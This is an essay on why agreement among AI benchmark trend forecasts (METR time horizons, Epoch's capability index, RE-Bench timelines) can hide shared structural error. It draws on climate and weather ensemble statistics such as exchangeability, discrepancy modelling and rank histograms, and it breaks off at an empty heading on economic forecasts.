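# Separating forecast spread from structural error in AI capability trend forecasts

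## Forecast spread and structural error

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, on which researchers test artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A benchmark series is the scores of successive AI models on one benchmark, in order of release date. A trend forecast fits a curve to such a series and extends it into the future. Any one benchmark has its quirks, so forecasters like to use several, and they often treat the disagreement among the resulting forecasts as a measure of the uncertainty. But forecasts that share a mistake can agree as closely as forecasts that are right, so a predicted date may be unreliable even when the forecasts from five series fall within a year of one another.

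Two forecasts from April 2025 show how this can happen. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Their first method extended a trend that METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found in the length of the software tasks AI models can complete. Their second method estimated when AI models would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems, then added time for the differences between these problems and real work at an AI company. Lifland's median date was 2027 by the METR trend and 2028 by RE-Bench, while Jurkovic's was 2027 by both.

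This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because the two routes overlap. RE-Bench problems are also part of the task suite behind METR's trend, and the largest single item in the time Lifland added after RE-Bench, 18 months at the median, comes from that trend. Both routes also rely on tasks graded by code, so neither provides much evidence about work that only a person can judge. In May 2025 Lifland revised both models after feedback, and both medians moved by two years, to 2029 and 2030, remaining one year apart. A revision doesn't test a forecast against what happened, so the new dates may be no better than the old ones. But the one-year gap had not indicated how far the two medians could move together.

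Lifland and Jurkovic distinguished the gap between forecasts from the uncertainty. Lifland's 80% interval for the METR route ran from 2025 to 2039. The agreement also depended on who was forecasting. Professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch used the RE-Bench method with their own judgements and arrived at 2032.

### How a trend forecast is made

The forecaster chooses a series and a scale for its scores, fits a curve, and extends it to a date (how high will the score be in 2028?) or to a threshold (when will the score pass some level?). The target is the quantity the forecaster predicts.

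The scale matters because percentages stop at 100. Once AI models have gone from 20% to 90% on a benchmark, the next model cannot gain another 70 points, however much better it is. Forecasters therefore prefer scales without a ceiling, often logarithmic ones, on which steady doubling appears as a straight line.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the trend in task length, includes a simple forecast of when a model will succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person a month of working hours, or 167 hours. It starts from o1, an OpenAI model that could complete 39-minute tasks at that success rate. Reaching 167 hours takes about eight more doublings, or 4.8 years from o1's release at one doubling every 218 days. The forecast depends heavily on the growth rate. If doubling takes twice as long, the date is delayed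 by another 4.8 years, whereas halving o1's starting value delays it by only 0.6 years.

The shape of the curve is harder to check. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits an exponential because straight lines and hyperbolas fitted its data up to March 2025 much worse, and because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. But a logistic curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off, also looks exponential early on, as METR acknowledges, so data from before a slowdown cannot rule one out.

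### The time horizon and the capability index

Two measures that recur in these forecasts both use the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and equals one half when x is 0.

METR's measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits the formula

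p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives 0.6 as a rough average of β on the original task suite, with logarithms to base 2. A model with that β and a horizon of one hour has a predicted chance of success of about 65% on a half-hour task, 35% on a two-hour task and 23% on a four-hour task. The hour describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, which is usually several times less.

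Kwa and colleagues plot the logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The measure is limited by the length of the longest tasks available, and METR's page from mid-2026 marks values above 16 hours as unreliable. METR has since published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks.

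Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, does without human times. It publishes a capability index, which is one score per AI model, estimated from its results on many benchmarks; Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe each result by the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the capability of the AI model, D the difficulty of the benchmark and α its slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand. Many AI models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, and these overlaps let the fit place all the benchmarks and all the models on one scale, even though no model has taken every test. The units are arbitrary: Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

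The slope shows how sharply a benchmark separates models of similar capability. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, but a model must gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML (slope 0.08) and only about 13 on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). A benchmark barely separates models whose capability is far above or below its difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares this to the limited range of a measuring instrument. In its toy calculation for one mathematics benchmark, a score of 50% determines a model's index value to within about 0.75 points, and a score of 95% only to within about 4.

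Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully capture what an AI model can do. They use one for simplicity and forecast by drawing a straight line through the index values of the models that set a record on release.

### Sampling error, structural error and shared error

An ensemble is a set of forecasts of the same target made from different series or models. Its spread is how much those forecasts differ, usually given as a standard deviation. Whether an error shows up in the spread depends on the error's source.

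Sampling error comes from having few tasks, runs or AI models, and it shrinks with more data of the same kind. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence for an upper bound. When METR (2026) expanded its task suite in January, the upper bound for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

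Structural error, which statisticians also call discrepancy, comes from the form of the model or the measure, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. METR's formula assumes that tasks get harder for AI in step with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxes this assumption. If the assumption is wrong, METR could run ten times as many tasks of the same sort and still get the horizon wrong. Programming mistakes also count as structural error. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed that their code had overstated how much AI would speed up research along the way, an error that shifted the median by about nine months and that more benchmark data would not have corrected.

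Some structural errors affect only one series. For example, a fault in the link between human time and difficulty would distort a forecast based on time horizons but not one based on Epoch's index, which uses no human times. The resulting divergence would widen the spread, but nobody could tell from the spread which forecast was wrong. Analysts' choices can have a similar effect within a single series, since different ways of processing the same results give different time horizons.

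Shared error is the part of structural error common to all members of an ensemble. It cancels when one forecast is subtracted from another. Suppose the forecasts from three series are 2028, 2029 and 2030, and all three rely on a growth rate that is about to fall. If the slowdown delays each threshold by four years, the forecasts should have been 2032, 2033 and 2034. The standard deviation is one year in either case.

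Structural error has several plausible sources. Ho and colleagues mention a slowdown in the growth of training compute, which would alter many trends at once. METR named two more after comparing trends in several domains in 2025. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through training. Benchmark builders may also pick domains where progress is about to come, leaving slower domains without trend data.

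Sampling error can also shift several forecasts in the same direction when they use the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues note that a sample that happens to contain too many hard tasks lowers the measured horizon of every AI model. A larger sample fixes this, so the effect does not count as shared error here.

The distinction matters for a common kind of argument that draws on many benchmarks. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance at more than 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement (Clark, 2026). He grants that every benchmark has "idiosyncratic flaws" and rests much of his case on the aggregate trend. Looking at many benchmarks together helps with such flaws, because errors peculiar to single benchmarks partly cancel, but it doesn't address a flaw they all share. Using the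 spread of the forecasts to measure uncertainty requires a much stronger assumption, roughly that the forecasts and the truth are exchangeable, meaning that our judgements about them would stay the same if someone swapped their labels.

A confidence interval around a single trend can leave out major sources of uncertainty. Kwa and colleagues give an 80% interval about two years wide for when AI will reach a one-month time horizon. The interval reflects the limited number of tasks, runs and AI models, noise in the human completion times, and some analysis choices. It excludes future changes in the trend and differences between test tasks and real ones. They attribute most of the uncertainty to these two sources.

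### The score and the capability it stands for

A forecast may target a future score or the capability that the score is a proxy for, and it can be right about the score but wrong about the capability.

If an AI model reaches a 167-hour horizon on METR's tasks on the predicted day, the forecast of the score is correct, but the model may still be unable to take over a month of an engineer's work. METR's standard tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria that code can check, and the people whose times set the human baseline lack the background an employee has. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do eight hours of a professional's day-to-day work. The capability index has the same weakness because developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that the index will then overestimate some of them.

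The effect on a forecast date depends on whether time horizons on real work are shorter than those on tests by a constant factor or grow at a different rate. With the 218-day doubling time, if horizons on real work are ten times shorter but grow just as fast, they reach the one-month threshold about two years later. If they start equal to test horizons but grow half as fast, they reach it 4.8 years later, and the delay increases with each further doubling of the threshold.

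METR wrote in 2025 that it did not know which of the two holds, and people who follow the question still disagree. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's suite, horizons are two or three times shorter on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies and around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. It finds no sign that the gap on internal tasks is growing rapidly. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI and concludes that real work falls further behind the forecasts every month, including extrapolations of METR's trend. His comparison of growth rates at OpenAI covers only June to October, a short period for estimating a rate. METR's latest update tries to address the problem by adding tasks that require judgement,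 including one in which AI models design new evaluations and METR's researchers, rather than a program, score the results.

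## What the spread of an ensemble can and cannot reveal

Suppose several benchmark series each give a forecast of the same target, say the yearly growth in AI models' time horizon on real work. Write the forecast from series i as

X_i = T + δ + r_i

Here T is the true value, δ is the shared error, and r_i is the error specific to series i, whether it comes from a small sample or a fault in that benchmark. The r_i average out to zero over many series because δ includes any error they have in common.

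The spread depends only on the series' own errors, because T and the shared error δ cancel in the difference between any two series: X_i − X_j = r_i − r_j. As the number of series grows, their own errors average out and the mean approaches T + δ, however large δ is, so averaging doesn't isolate T.

### Why more series cannot isolate the shared error

The forecasts scatter around three doublings a year in exactly the same way whether true growth is three and the shared error is zero, or true growth is two and every series overstates it by one. Statisticians call the true growth rate T and the shared error δ non-identifiable, because the data depend only on their sum. More series therefore cannot settle a dispute between someone who thinks benchmarks overstate growth and someone who thinks they don't, since both can expect the same results from the next hundred.

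Prior beliefs can split the sum T + δ into its parts, but the result then depends on those beliefs. Suppose a forecaster has an unlimited number of series and so knows that T + δ is exactly 3. Beforehand, the forecaster expected T to be about 2, with a standard deviation of 1, and δ to be about 0, with a standard deviation of 0.75. If both beliefs follow normal distributions, Bayes' theorem moves the estimate of T from 2 towards 3 by the fraction 1²/(1² + 0.75²), or 64%, which gives 2.64 with a standard deviation of 0.60. A colleague who has the same prior for T but uses a standard deviation of 1.5 for δ, the shared error, ends up at 2.31 with a standard deviation of 0.83. Both already have unlimited data, so another series would not bring their estimates any closer together.

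The climate scientists Annan and Hargreaves (2011), in *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles*, use an identity that shows what is missing:

average squared error of the members = variance of the members + squared error of their mean

If five forecasts put growth at 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0 doublings a year, and true growth turns out to be 1.5, their average squared error is 2.75. This is the sum of the variance of the forecasts, 0.5, and the squared error of their mean, 2.25. A forecaster can calculate the variance on the day of the forecast but needs the outcome to calculate the squared error of the mean.

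Cross-validation within the ensemble has the same limit. A forecaster can leave out each series in turn and predict it from the others. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations from multiple climate models* (2017) includes a check of this kind to see whether the climate models in an ensemble are exchangeable with one another. The check suits that purpose, but the prediction and the left-out series both contain T + δ, so the shared error cancels and the ensemble can pass however large δ is.

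Information about the shared error δ has to come from outside the ensemble. Past forecasts provide some once their outcomes are known, because the forecaster can then subtract T from them. Direct measurements of the target, such as trials on real work, can also provide some. In both cases the forecaster must assume that δ will be similar in future.

### Exchangeable series

To learn more from an ensemble, a forecaster has to state how its members relate to one another and to the truth. The usual starting assumption about the members is exchangeability, which means that swapping their labels leaves our joint probability distribution for them unchanged. mogp-emulator's *Definition of Term*, a page of documentation for statistical software, also defines a weaker version, second-order exchangeability, which requires only that every member have the same expected value and variance and that every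 pair have the same covariance.

Series can be exchangeable without being independent. Five series may share an error because all their tasks are easy to grade, and a forecaster can still treat them as exchangeable if there is no reason to expect one pair to agree more closely than another. METR's trend and RE-Bench share tasks, which is a reason to expect closer agreement between them. A forecaster who expects coding benchmarks to show faster growth than the rest also cannot treat the whole set as exchangeable.

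Dropping or grouping ensemble members can help make exchangeability a reasonable assumption. Astfalck, Williamson and colleagues (2023), in *Coexchangeable process modelling for uncertainty quantification in joint climate reconstruction*, kept one simulation from each climate-modelling group for this reason. A forecaster of AI capabilities could likewise keep one series from each family of overlapping benchmarks.

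Weather forecasters can test whether the members of an ensemble are exchangeable because they issue forecasts every day. If the members are exchangeable, each should rank lowest, highest and everywhere in between equally often. *Post-processing multi-ensemble temperature and precipitation forecasts through an Exchangeable Gamma Normal model* (2018) describes a Canadian ensemble whose even- and odd-numbered members come from different weather models. For precipitation, the whole ensemble would fail the test, and the remedy is to split it into exchangeable parts. Five benchmark growth rates produce only one ranking, which is almost no data for the test, so the forecaster has to defend exchangeability by argument.

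If the assumption holds, a theorem allows the forecaster to write each member as

X_i = M + R_i

M is a component common to all members. The residuals R_i have mean zero and equal variance, and they are uncorrelated with M and with one another. The covariance between any two members therefore equals the variance of M, and the rest of each member's variance comes from its residual. mogp-emulator's *Discussion: Adjusting Exchangeable Beliefs* states the result for an infinite sequence, so the forecaster has to treat the five series as the first five in such a sequence. This is an idealisation, since only a limited number of benchmarks exist.

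In the earlier notation, M is T + δ and R_i is r_i. The theorem describes how the members relate to one another, so it would hold even if M were far from the truth.

### Connecting the ensemble to the truth

The statisticians Rougier, Goldstein and House (2013), in *Second-Order Exchangeability Analysis for Multimodel Ensembles*, supply the missing connection with a further assumption, coexchangeability. It requires the truth to have the same covariance with every member of the ensemble. The truth then takes the form

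T = A·M + U

where A is a multiplier that the forecaster specifies in advance and U is the discrepancy, which is uncorrelated with M and with the residuals. (When each forecast has many components, such as temperatures at many places, A is a matrix.)

Equal covariance is a substantial claim about benchmarks, because it means the forecaster has no reason beforehand to think that one series tracks the truth better than another. A forecaster who thinks METR's new judgement-based tasks resemble real work more closely than short coding puzzles do should not give both the same covariance with real work. Astfalck and colleagues describe a related model by Chandler (2013) that gives each ensemble member its own weight, which would suit this forecaster better.

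The multiplier A represents how strongly growth in the series carries over to the target. If A is 1, an extra doubling a year in M raises the expected value of T by one doubling a year. If A is 0.5, the increase is half a doubling. An ensemble centred on three doublings a year then implies 1.5 doublings a year in the target, provided U is zero on average. Over two years, the target would grow eightfold, compared with 64-fold if A were 1. Whether time horizons on real work grow as fast as those on tests is unresolved and depends largely on A, which cannot be determined from the series themselves.

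The assumption that U is uncorrelated with M could also fail. Some of the growth on benchmarks may come from developers training on tasks similar to those in the benchmarks. In that case, the faster the series grows, the more it would tend to overstate progress on real work. A forecaster who believes this should choose an A below 1, so that only part of the extra growth carries over.

With A equal to 1, U is simply −δ, the shared error with its sign reversed. In an earlier talk, *A new statistical framework for analysing multi-model ensembles* (2010), Rougier and colleagues derived how far the mean of m members is likely to be from the truth:

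Var(T − X̄) = Var(U) + Var(R)/m

Adding members reduces the second term towards zero and leaves the first unchanged. The covariance between any two members' errors equals Var(U), so given enough past outcomes, a forecaster could estimate Var(U) from the tendency of forecasts for different series to miss in the same direction.

Without such a record, Var(U) is a matter of judgement. In their example, a reconstruction of winter temperatures, Rougier and colleagues took Var(R) mainly from the spread of the ensemble and Var(U) from judgements about the quality of the climate models. In a second version of the talk, they welcome the need to state such judgements explicitly. Although this puts a subjective number at the centre of the calculation, their case is good, because a forecaster who leaves Var(U) out is in effect judging it to be zero, which few people would defend.

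### Learning the discrepancy from observations

Sometimes a forecaster does have observations of the real process, and it is tempting to estimate the discrepancy from those. The standard method comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, who wanted to improve the predictions of a single computer model, or simulator, and illustrated their approach with data from a nuclear radiation release at Tomsk. They write each observation as

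z = f(x, θ) + d(x) + e

Here f(x, θ) is the simulator's output under conditions x with adjustable parameters θ. The discrepancy d(x) is the gap between reality and that output, and e is measurement noise. For a trend forecast, f would be the fitted curve, x the date and θ the growth rate.

*Learning about physical parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) demonstrates the predictable consequences of leaving out d(x), using a simple machine that turns effort x into work. In theory the work equals βx, and the true efficiency β is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, so its output is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x), which falls further below the line 0.65x as x increases.

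*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) shows that when an analyst fits the straight line anyway, more data makes the analyst more certain of a wrong value. Eleven observations at efforts between 0.1 and 4 give an estimate of 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029, which is three standard deviations from the true value. With 91 observations, the estimate is 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, more than six standard deviations from the true value. Unlimited data would give exactly 0.565.

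The estimated slope also depends on the range of the data. With unlimited observations, it would be 0.605 for efforts up to 2 and 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6. A slope that changes with the range is a sign that the true relationship is not a straight line, but the analyst only sees the change if the data extend far enough for the curve to show. O'Hagan remarks that even for this machine, detecting any curvature takes a lot of data.

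His other example is closer to the problem of forecasting a slowdown. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools, and its temperature peaks at time 2.24. The analyst fits a curve that rises and falls in roughly the right way. With 91 observations up to time 1, well before the peak, the estimated peak time is 5.00, with a standard deviation of 0.47. With observations up to time 2, the estimate falls to 3.61 and its standard deviation to 0.13. The second estimate is closer to the true peak time, but it is off by about ten standard deviations, compared with about six for the first.

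Kennedy and O'Hagan's remedy is to include d(x) and give it a prior distribution, usually a Gaussian process centred on zero, which is a probability distribution over curves. This prior treats the discrepancy as probably smooth and equally likely to be positive or negative. For the machine, the estimate of β becomes much less certain and still misses the true value of 0.65, but extra data no longer increase confidence in a wrong value. Predictions within the range of the data become accurate and improve with more observations.

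This vague prior fails in extrapolation. For any value of β, some curve d(x) makes up the difference between the straight line and reality, so the data cannot determine how much of the output to attribute to each. Within the range of the data this doesn't matter, because only the sum affects the prediction. Beyond that range, the observations provide less and less information about d(x), so it drifts back to its prior average of zero. The forecast then reverts to the straight line, even though the real machine still has friction. At an effort of 20 the machine produces 6.5 units of work, while a line with slope 0.565 gives 11.3. Knowing the true efficiency of 0.65 would make this forecast worse, because the line would then give 13.

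Better prior information helps. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan also tried a prior based on what an engineer would know about friction, namely that the loss is zero at zero effort, hardly changes at first, and then grows. They recovered the true efficiency only with realistic priors like this one. O'Hagan warns that extrapolation requires even more prior information, because the analyst needs to know how the discrepancy behaves outside the range of the data.

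AI forecasters rarely have anything as dependable as friction to guide them. They may have grounds for guessing the sign of the discrepancy, for instance that benchmark tasks are easier to train for than real work, but not for guessing how it will change over the next three years. The form of the discrepancy model is also a simplification. mogp-emulator's *Discussion: Why Model Discrepancy?* points out that the discrepancy has no "true" value and is a tool for representing a complicated difference in a manageable way.

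A forecaster can fit several curves, such as an exponential, a logistic and a hyperbola, and average them according to how well each explains the data. This shows how much the forecast depends on the choice among those curves, but it leaves out any error that all of them share. Williamson and Goldstein (2015), in *Posterior Belief Assessment*, also object that assigning probabilities to a list of models in this way presupposes that one of them is true, which analysts of complex problems already know to be false.

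### Two readings of an ensemble

People who use an ensemble without a discrepancy term usually rely on one of two assumptions about where the truth lies, often without saying which. Annan and Hargreaves set them out side by side. On the truth-centred reading, the members scatter around the truth:

X_i = T + e_i

On the other reading, the truth is statistically indistinguishable from the members. Both scatter around a common centre M, with the same variance:

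X_i = M + e_i and T = M + e_T

The truth-centred case and the case where the truth is one more draw are both special cases of the coexchangeable model with A equal to 1. Var(U) is zero in the first and equals Var(R) in the second.

The choice between these readings can change the estimated range a great deal. Annan and Hargreaves's blog post *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* (2010) applies both to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The same set of climate models gives a 90% range of 2.7 to 3.4°C if we assume the models centre on the truth, and 2.1 to 4.4°C if we assume the truth is one more draw from the same distribution as the models.

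Counting shows why the ranges differ so much. If the forecasts centre on the truth, each one is equally likely to be too high or too low. Five independent forecasts all miss on the same side one time in sixteen, so there is a 94% probability that the truth lies between the lowest and the highest. If the truth is instead one more draw from the same distribution as the forecasts, it is equally likely to take any of six positions in the ranking. Two of those positions are outside the range, so the probability falls to 67%.

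The difference grows with the size of the ensemble. Among 25 forecasts, the range spanned by the middle eleven has a 96% probability of containing the truth on the truth-centred reading, but only 38% if the truth is one more draw.

Annan and Hargreaves consider the truth-centred reading implausible. Nobody knows the truth, so nobody can build models that scatter evenly around it. The reading also implies that anyone could make almost perfect predictions by averaging enough models, without learning anything new about the climate. Scientists also routinely find that observations lie some distance from the ensemble mean.

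Treating the truth as one more draw is easier to justify, in their view. Modellers make many uncertain choices, and if the variety of those choices matches the size of their actual errors, the truth will lie about as far from the ensemble's centre as a typical model does. This can hold even if the centre is wrong, but the spread must be the right size, which a forecaster can only check against outcomes. The usual check is to rank the ensemble's forecasts and count how often the observed value falls at each position. For a reliable ensemble, the counts are roughly equal.

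This more cautious reading assumes that the truth is exchangeable with the benchmark series, so a forecaster should be willing to swap the label of the truth with that of any series. The assumption is doubtful for AI benchmarks because forecasters already know that real work differs from nearly all of them, for instance in being harder to grade. If such differences affect growth, the truth may lie outside the range of the series much more often than the counting argument suggests. Forecasters can avoid the assumption by adding a separate allowance for shared error, but they then have to justify its size.

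### Five series and three standard deviations

The five hypothetical series above, which grow at 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0 doublings a year, allow a direct comparison of the assumptions. The forecaster wants to know how fast time horizons on real work will grow over the next two years. The series' growth rates have a mean of 3.0, a variance of 0.625 (dividing by four, as is usual when estimating from a sample of five) and a standard deviation of 0.79. In this example, A is 1, the series' own errors are independent, and the forecaster has no other information about T.

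If the series centre on the truth, the variance of the error in their mean is 0.625/5, and the standard deviation for the truth is 0.35. If the truth is one more draw from the same distribution, the variance increases by 0.625 and the standard deviation rises to 0.87. If the series centre on the truth apart from a shared error, and outside evidence suggests a standard deviation of 0.75 for that error, the variance is 0.625/5 + 0.75² and the standard deviation is 0.83.

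At three doublings a year, a time horizon grows 64-fold in two years. An error of one doubling a year changes that growth by a factor of four, so modest differences between the standard deviations produce large differences between the ranges. The table shows two-year growth for rates within one standard deviation of the mean, a range that contains the true rate about two times in three if the errors are normally distributed. The right-hand columns repeat the calculation for 25 series with the same mean and variance.

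| Assumption | Standard deviation, 5 series | Two-year growth, 5 series | Standard deviation, 25 series | Two-year growth, 25 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series centre on the truth | 0.35 | 39- to 104-fold | 0.16 | 51- to 80-fold |
| Truth is one more draw | 0.87 | 19- to 213-fold | 0.81 | 21- to 196-fold |
| Series centre on the truth apart from a shared error | 0.83 | 20- to 202-fold | 0.77 | 22- to 185-fold |

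Twenty more series cut the standard deviation by more than half if the series centre on the truth. Under the other two assumptions they barely change it, because only the term that the forecaster divides by the number of series shrinks, from 0.125 to 0.025. With unlimited series, the standard deviation would be 0.79 if the truth is one more draw and 0.75 with the shared error. (Overlap between benchmarks would make even the shrinking term fall more slowly, because correlated series carry less information than their number suggests.)

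More series do improve the estimate of the spread itself. If the growth rates follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying standard deviation is about 0.47 to 2.27 with five series and 0.62 to 1.10 with 25. The ranges in the table ignore this uncertainty, so those for five series are somewhat too narrow.

The last two rows are similar only by coincidence, and they differ more if the five series agree more closely. Suppose the series grow at 2.50, 2.75, 3.00, 3.25 and 3.50 doublings a year, half as far apart as before. If the true growth rate is one more draw, its standard deviation also halves, to 0.43, and the two-year range narrows to between 35- and 117-fold. With the separate allowance for shared error, the standard deviation falls only from 0.83 to 0.77, and the range is still 22- to 186-fold.

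## Fields where outcomes soon test the forecasts

A forecaster who has outcomes can measure the shared error instead of assuming a size for it. Siegert, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *A Bayesian framework for verification and recalibration of ensemble forecasts*, describe a model by Weigel and colleagues (2009) that shows how. On each occasion t,

y_t = s_t + ε_t

x_{t,i} = s_t + d_t + η_{t,i}

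Here y is the outcome and x_i is the i-th forecast. Both contain a predictable part s, all the forecasts contain the same error d, and ε and η are independent noise. Two forecasts therefore have covariance Var(s) + Var(d), while a forecast and the outcome have covariance Var(s), so the difference is Var(d), the variance of the shared error. A constant bias does not change the covariances, but it makes the average forecast differ from the average outcome.

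Each occasion gives only one value of d, whether there were five forecasts or 500. If the errors are normal and the occasions independent, an estimate of the shared error's standard deviation from n occasions has a relative standard error of at least 1/√(2n). That is 22% for ten occasions, 10% for 50 and 3% for 600. Few AI forecasts have resolved so far, but some other fields have hundreds of outcomes.

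### Weather

The simplest check compares an ensemble's spread with its error. If the observed weather is exchangeable with the R members of an ensemble, the average squared error of the ensemble mean equals the average variance of the members multiplied by 1 + 1/R. The multiplier is 1.2 for five members and 1.02 for 50. After this correction, the ratio of spread to error should be close to 1, and a lower ratio means the ensemble is too confident.

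Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part II*, checked this ratio before scaling up an ensemble built from 29 machine-learning weather models, each trained separately from scratch. In a 58-member version, the ratio had reached about 1 for all variables at ten days ahead. They then ran 7,424 members for each day of summer 2023. They treat a realistic spread as a prerequisite for scaling up, because extra members only sample the same forecast distribution more finely. The larger ensemble left fewer outcomes outside its range, but this would happen with almost any ensemble, because the highest and lowest members move apart as more are added.

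A ratio of 1 can also come from two faults that cancel. Suppose the weather's deviation from the centre of a large ensemble has variance 1, and a constant bias adds another 1 to the mean squared error. An ensemble with variance 2 would pass the check even though it is both biased and too wide.

The rank histogram, a chart of how often the observation falls at each position among the ranked members, can distinguish these faults. If the observation is exchangeable with five members, it has a 17% chance of falling at each of the six positions. If the members have half the standard deviation they should, the observation falls below all of them 29% of the time and above all of them another 29%, so the histogram is U-shaped. Too much spread produces a hump in the middle. If the spread is right but every member is too cold by one standard deviation, the observation falls above all five 45% of the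 time and below all five 3% of the time, so the histogram slopes.

But different faults can produce the same shape, as Hamill (2001) showed in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*. A bias that varies with conditions can produce a U-shape, which forecasters commonly read as too little spread. If the five members are too cold by one standard deviation on half the days and too warm by the same amount on the other half, each end position receives 24% of the observations even though the spread is correct. Widening the ensemble would flatten the histogram without removing the bias on any day, so an unreliable ensemble can have a flat histogram. Errors in the observations can also distort the shape.

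Real ensembles often fail these checks. *Post-processing multi-ensemble temperature and precipitation forecasts through an Exchangeable Gamma Normal model* includes histograms for the Canadian, American and European ensembles' three-day-ahead precipitation forecasts for a Quebec river basin throughout 2014. All three were biased and had too little spread. Pooling raw ensembles from several centres may improve reliability, but the pooled ensemble was still uncalibrated.

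#### Differences between models

When an ensemble contains several runs of each model, the forecaster can also compare the spread between models with the spread within them. If all the runs are exchangeable, the averages of the models should differ only because each is an average of a limited number of runs. With n runs per model, this means that

n × (variance of the model averages) / (average variance within a model)

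should be close to 1. A much larger ratio shows that runs of the same model resemble one another more than runs of different models do, so a forecaster should not treat all the runs as exchangeable.

The ensemble built by Mahesh and colleagues has 256 runs of each of its 29 models, enough to reveal small differences between the models. If the models' true averages differed with a standard deviation of only a tenth of the spread within a model, the expected ratio would be about 3.6. But the calculation doesn't use the observed weather, so all 29 models could share a large bias and still produce a ratio of 1.

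#### Recalibration

Forecasters can use past errors to correct the next forecast. Gneiting and colleagues (2005) proposed a regression for this, called ensemble model output statistics:

Y = a + b₁X₁ + … + b_KX_K + √(c + dS²) · ε

Y is the weather to be predicted, the X's are the K members, S is their standard deviation and ε is a standard normal variable. The forecaster estimates a, the b's, c and d from past forecasts and outcomes. The constant a corrects a steady bias, and the b's set the weight of each member. The terms containing c and d turn the spread into a stated uncertainty. If d is close to zero, errors have been no larger on days with a large spread than on other days, so the spread is a poor guide to the uncertainty. If c is large, substantial errors have occurred even when the members agreed.

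Suppose that c is 4 and d is 0.5, with temperatures in degrees Celsius. The standard deviation of the forecast is then 2.1°C when the members' spread is 1°C and 3.5°C when the spread is 4°C. Even if all the members agree exactly, the standard deviation is 2°C. A forecaster working only from benchmark series has to set this kind of allowance by judgement.

Correcting a weather forecast requires a longer record of past outcomes when the predicted weather is unusual. For fairly ordinary conditions, Hamill (2006) suggests that the past few months or a year may contain enough similar cases. In both cases, the climate must be stable and the forecasting model must stay the same. Weather services improve their models, so forecasters may run one fixed model on many past dates to get a consistent record of its errors.

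A year of daily forecasts also contains fewer than 365 independent cases. Hamill warns that a significance test on a rank histogram requires cases far enough apart in time and space to count as independent. *Rank Histograms and Correlations* (2010) shows that correlation between ensemble members can also distort the histogram. Larger ensembles have more positions in the histogram, so with 50 members, a year of daily forecasts supplies only about seven observations per position.

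Seasonal forecasts resolve more slowly, so their record supports fewer conclusions. Siegert and colleagues analysed forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern of air pressure that affects European winters, for the 20 winters from 1992 to 2011. They allowed the forecasts and the real winters to differ in their average, their response to the predictable signal and their amount of noise. Ensemble members are exchangeable with reality only if all three match.

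Twenty winters of data were enough to reject exchangeability. With over 99% certainty, the ratio of predictable signal to noise was lower in the forecasts than in reality. But the 95% interval for the correlation between the ensemble mean and the outcome ran from 0.19 to 0.68, which means the forecasts could account for anywhere from about 4% to 46% of the variation between winters. A short record may therefore be enough to show that an ensemble is faulty, long before there is enough data to measure how useful it is.

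### Economic forecasts

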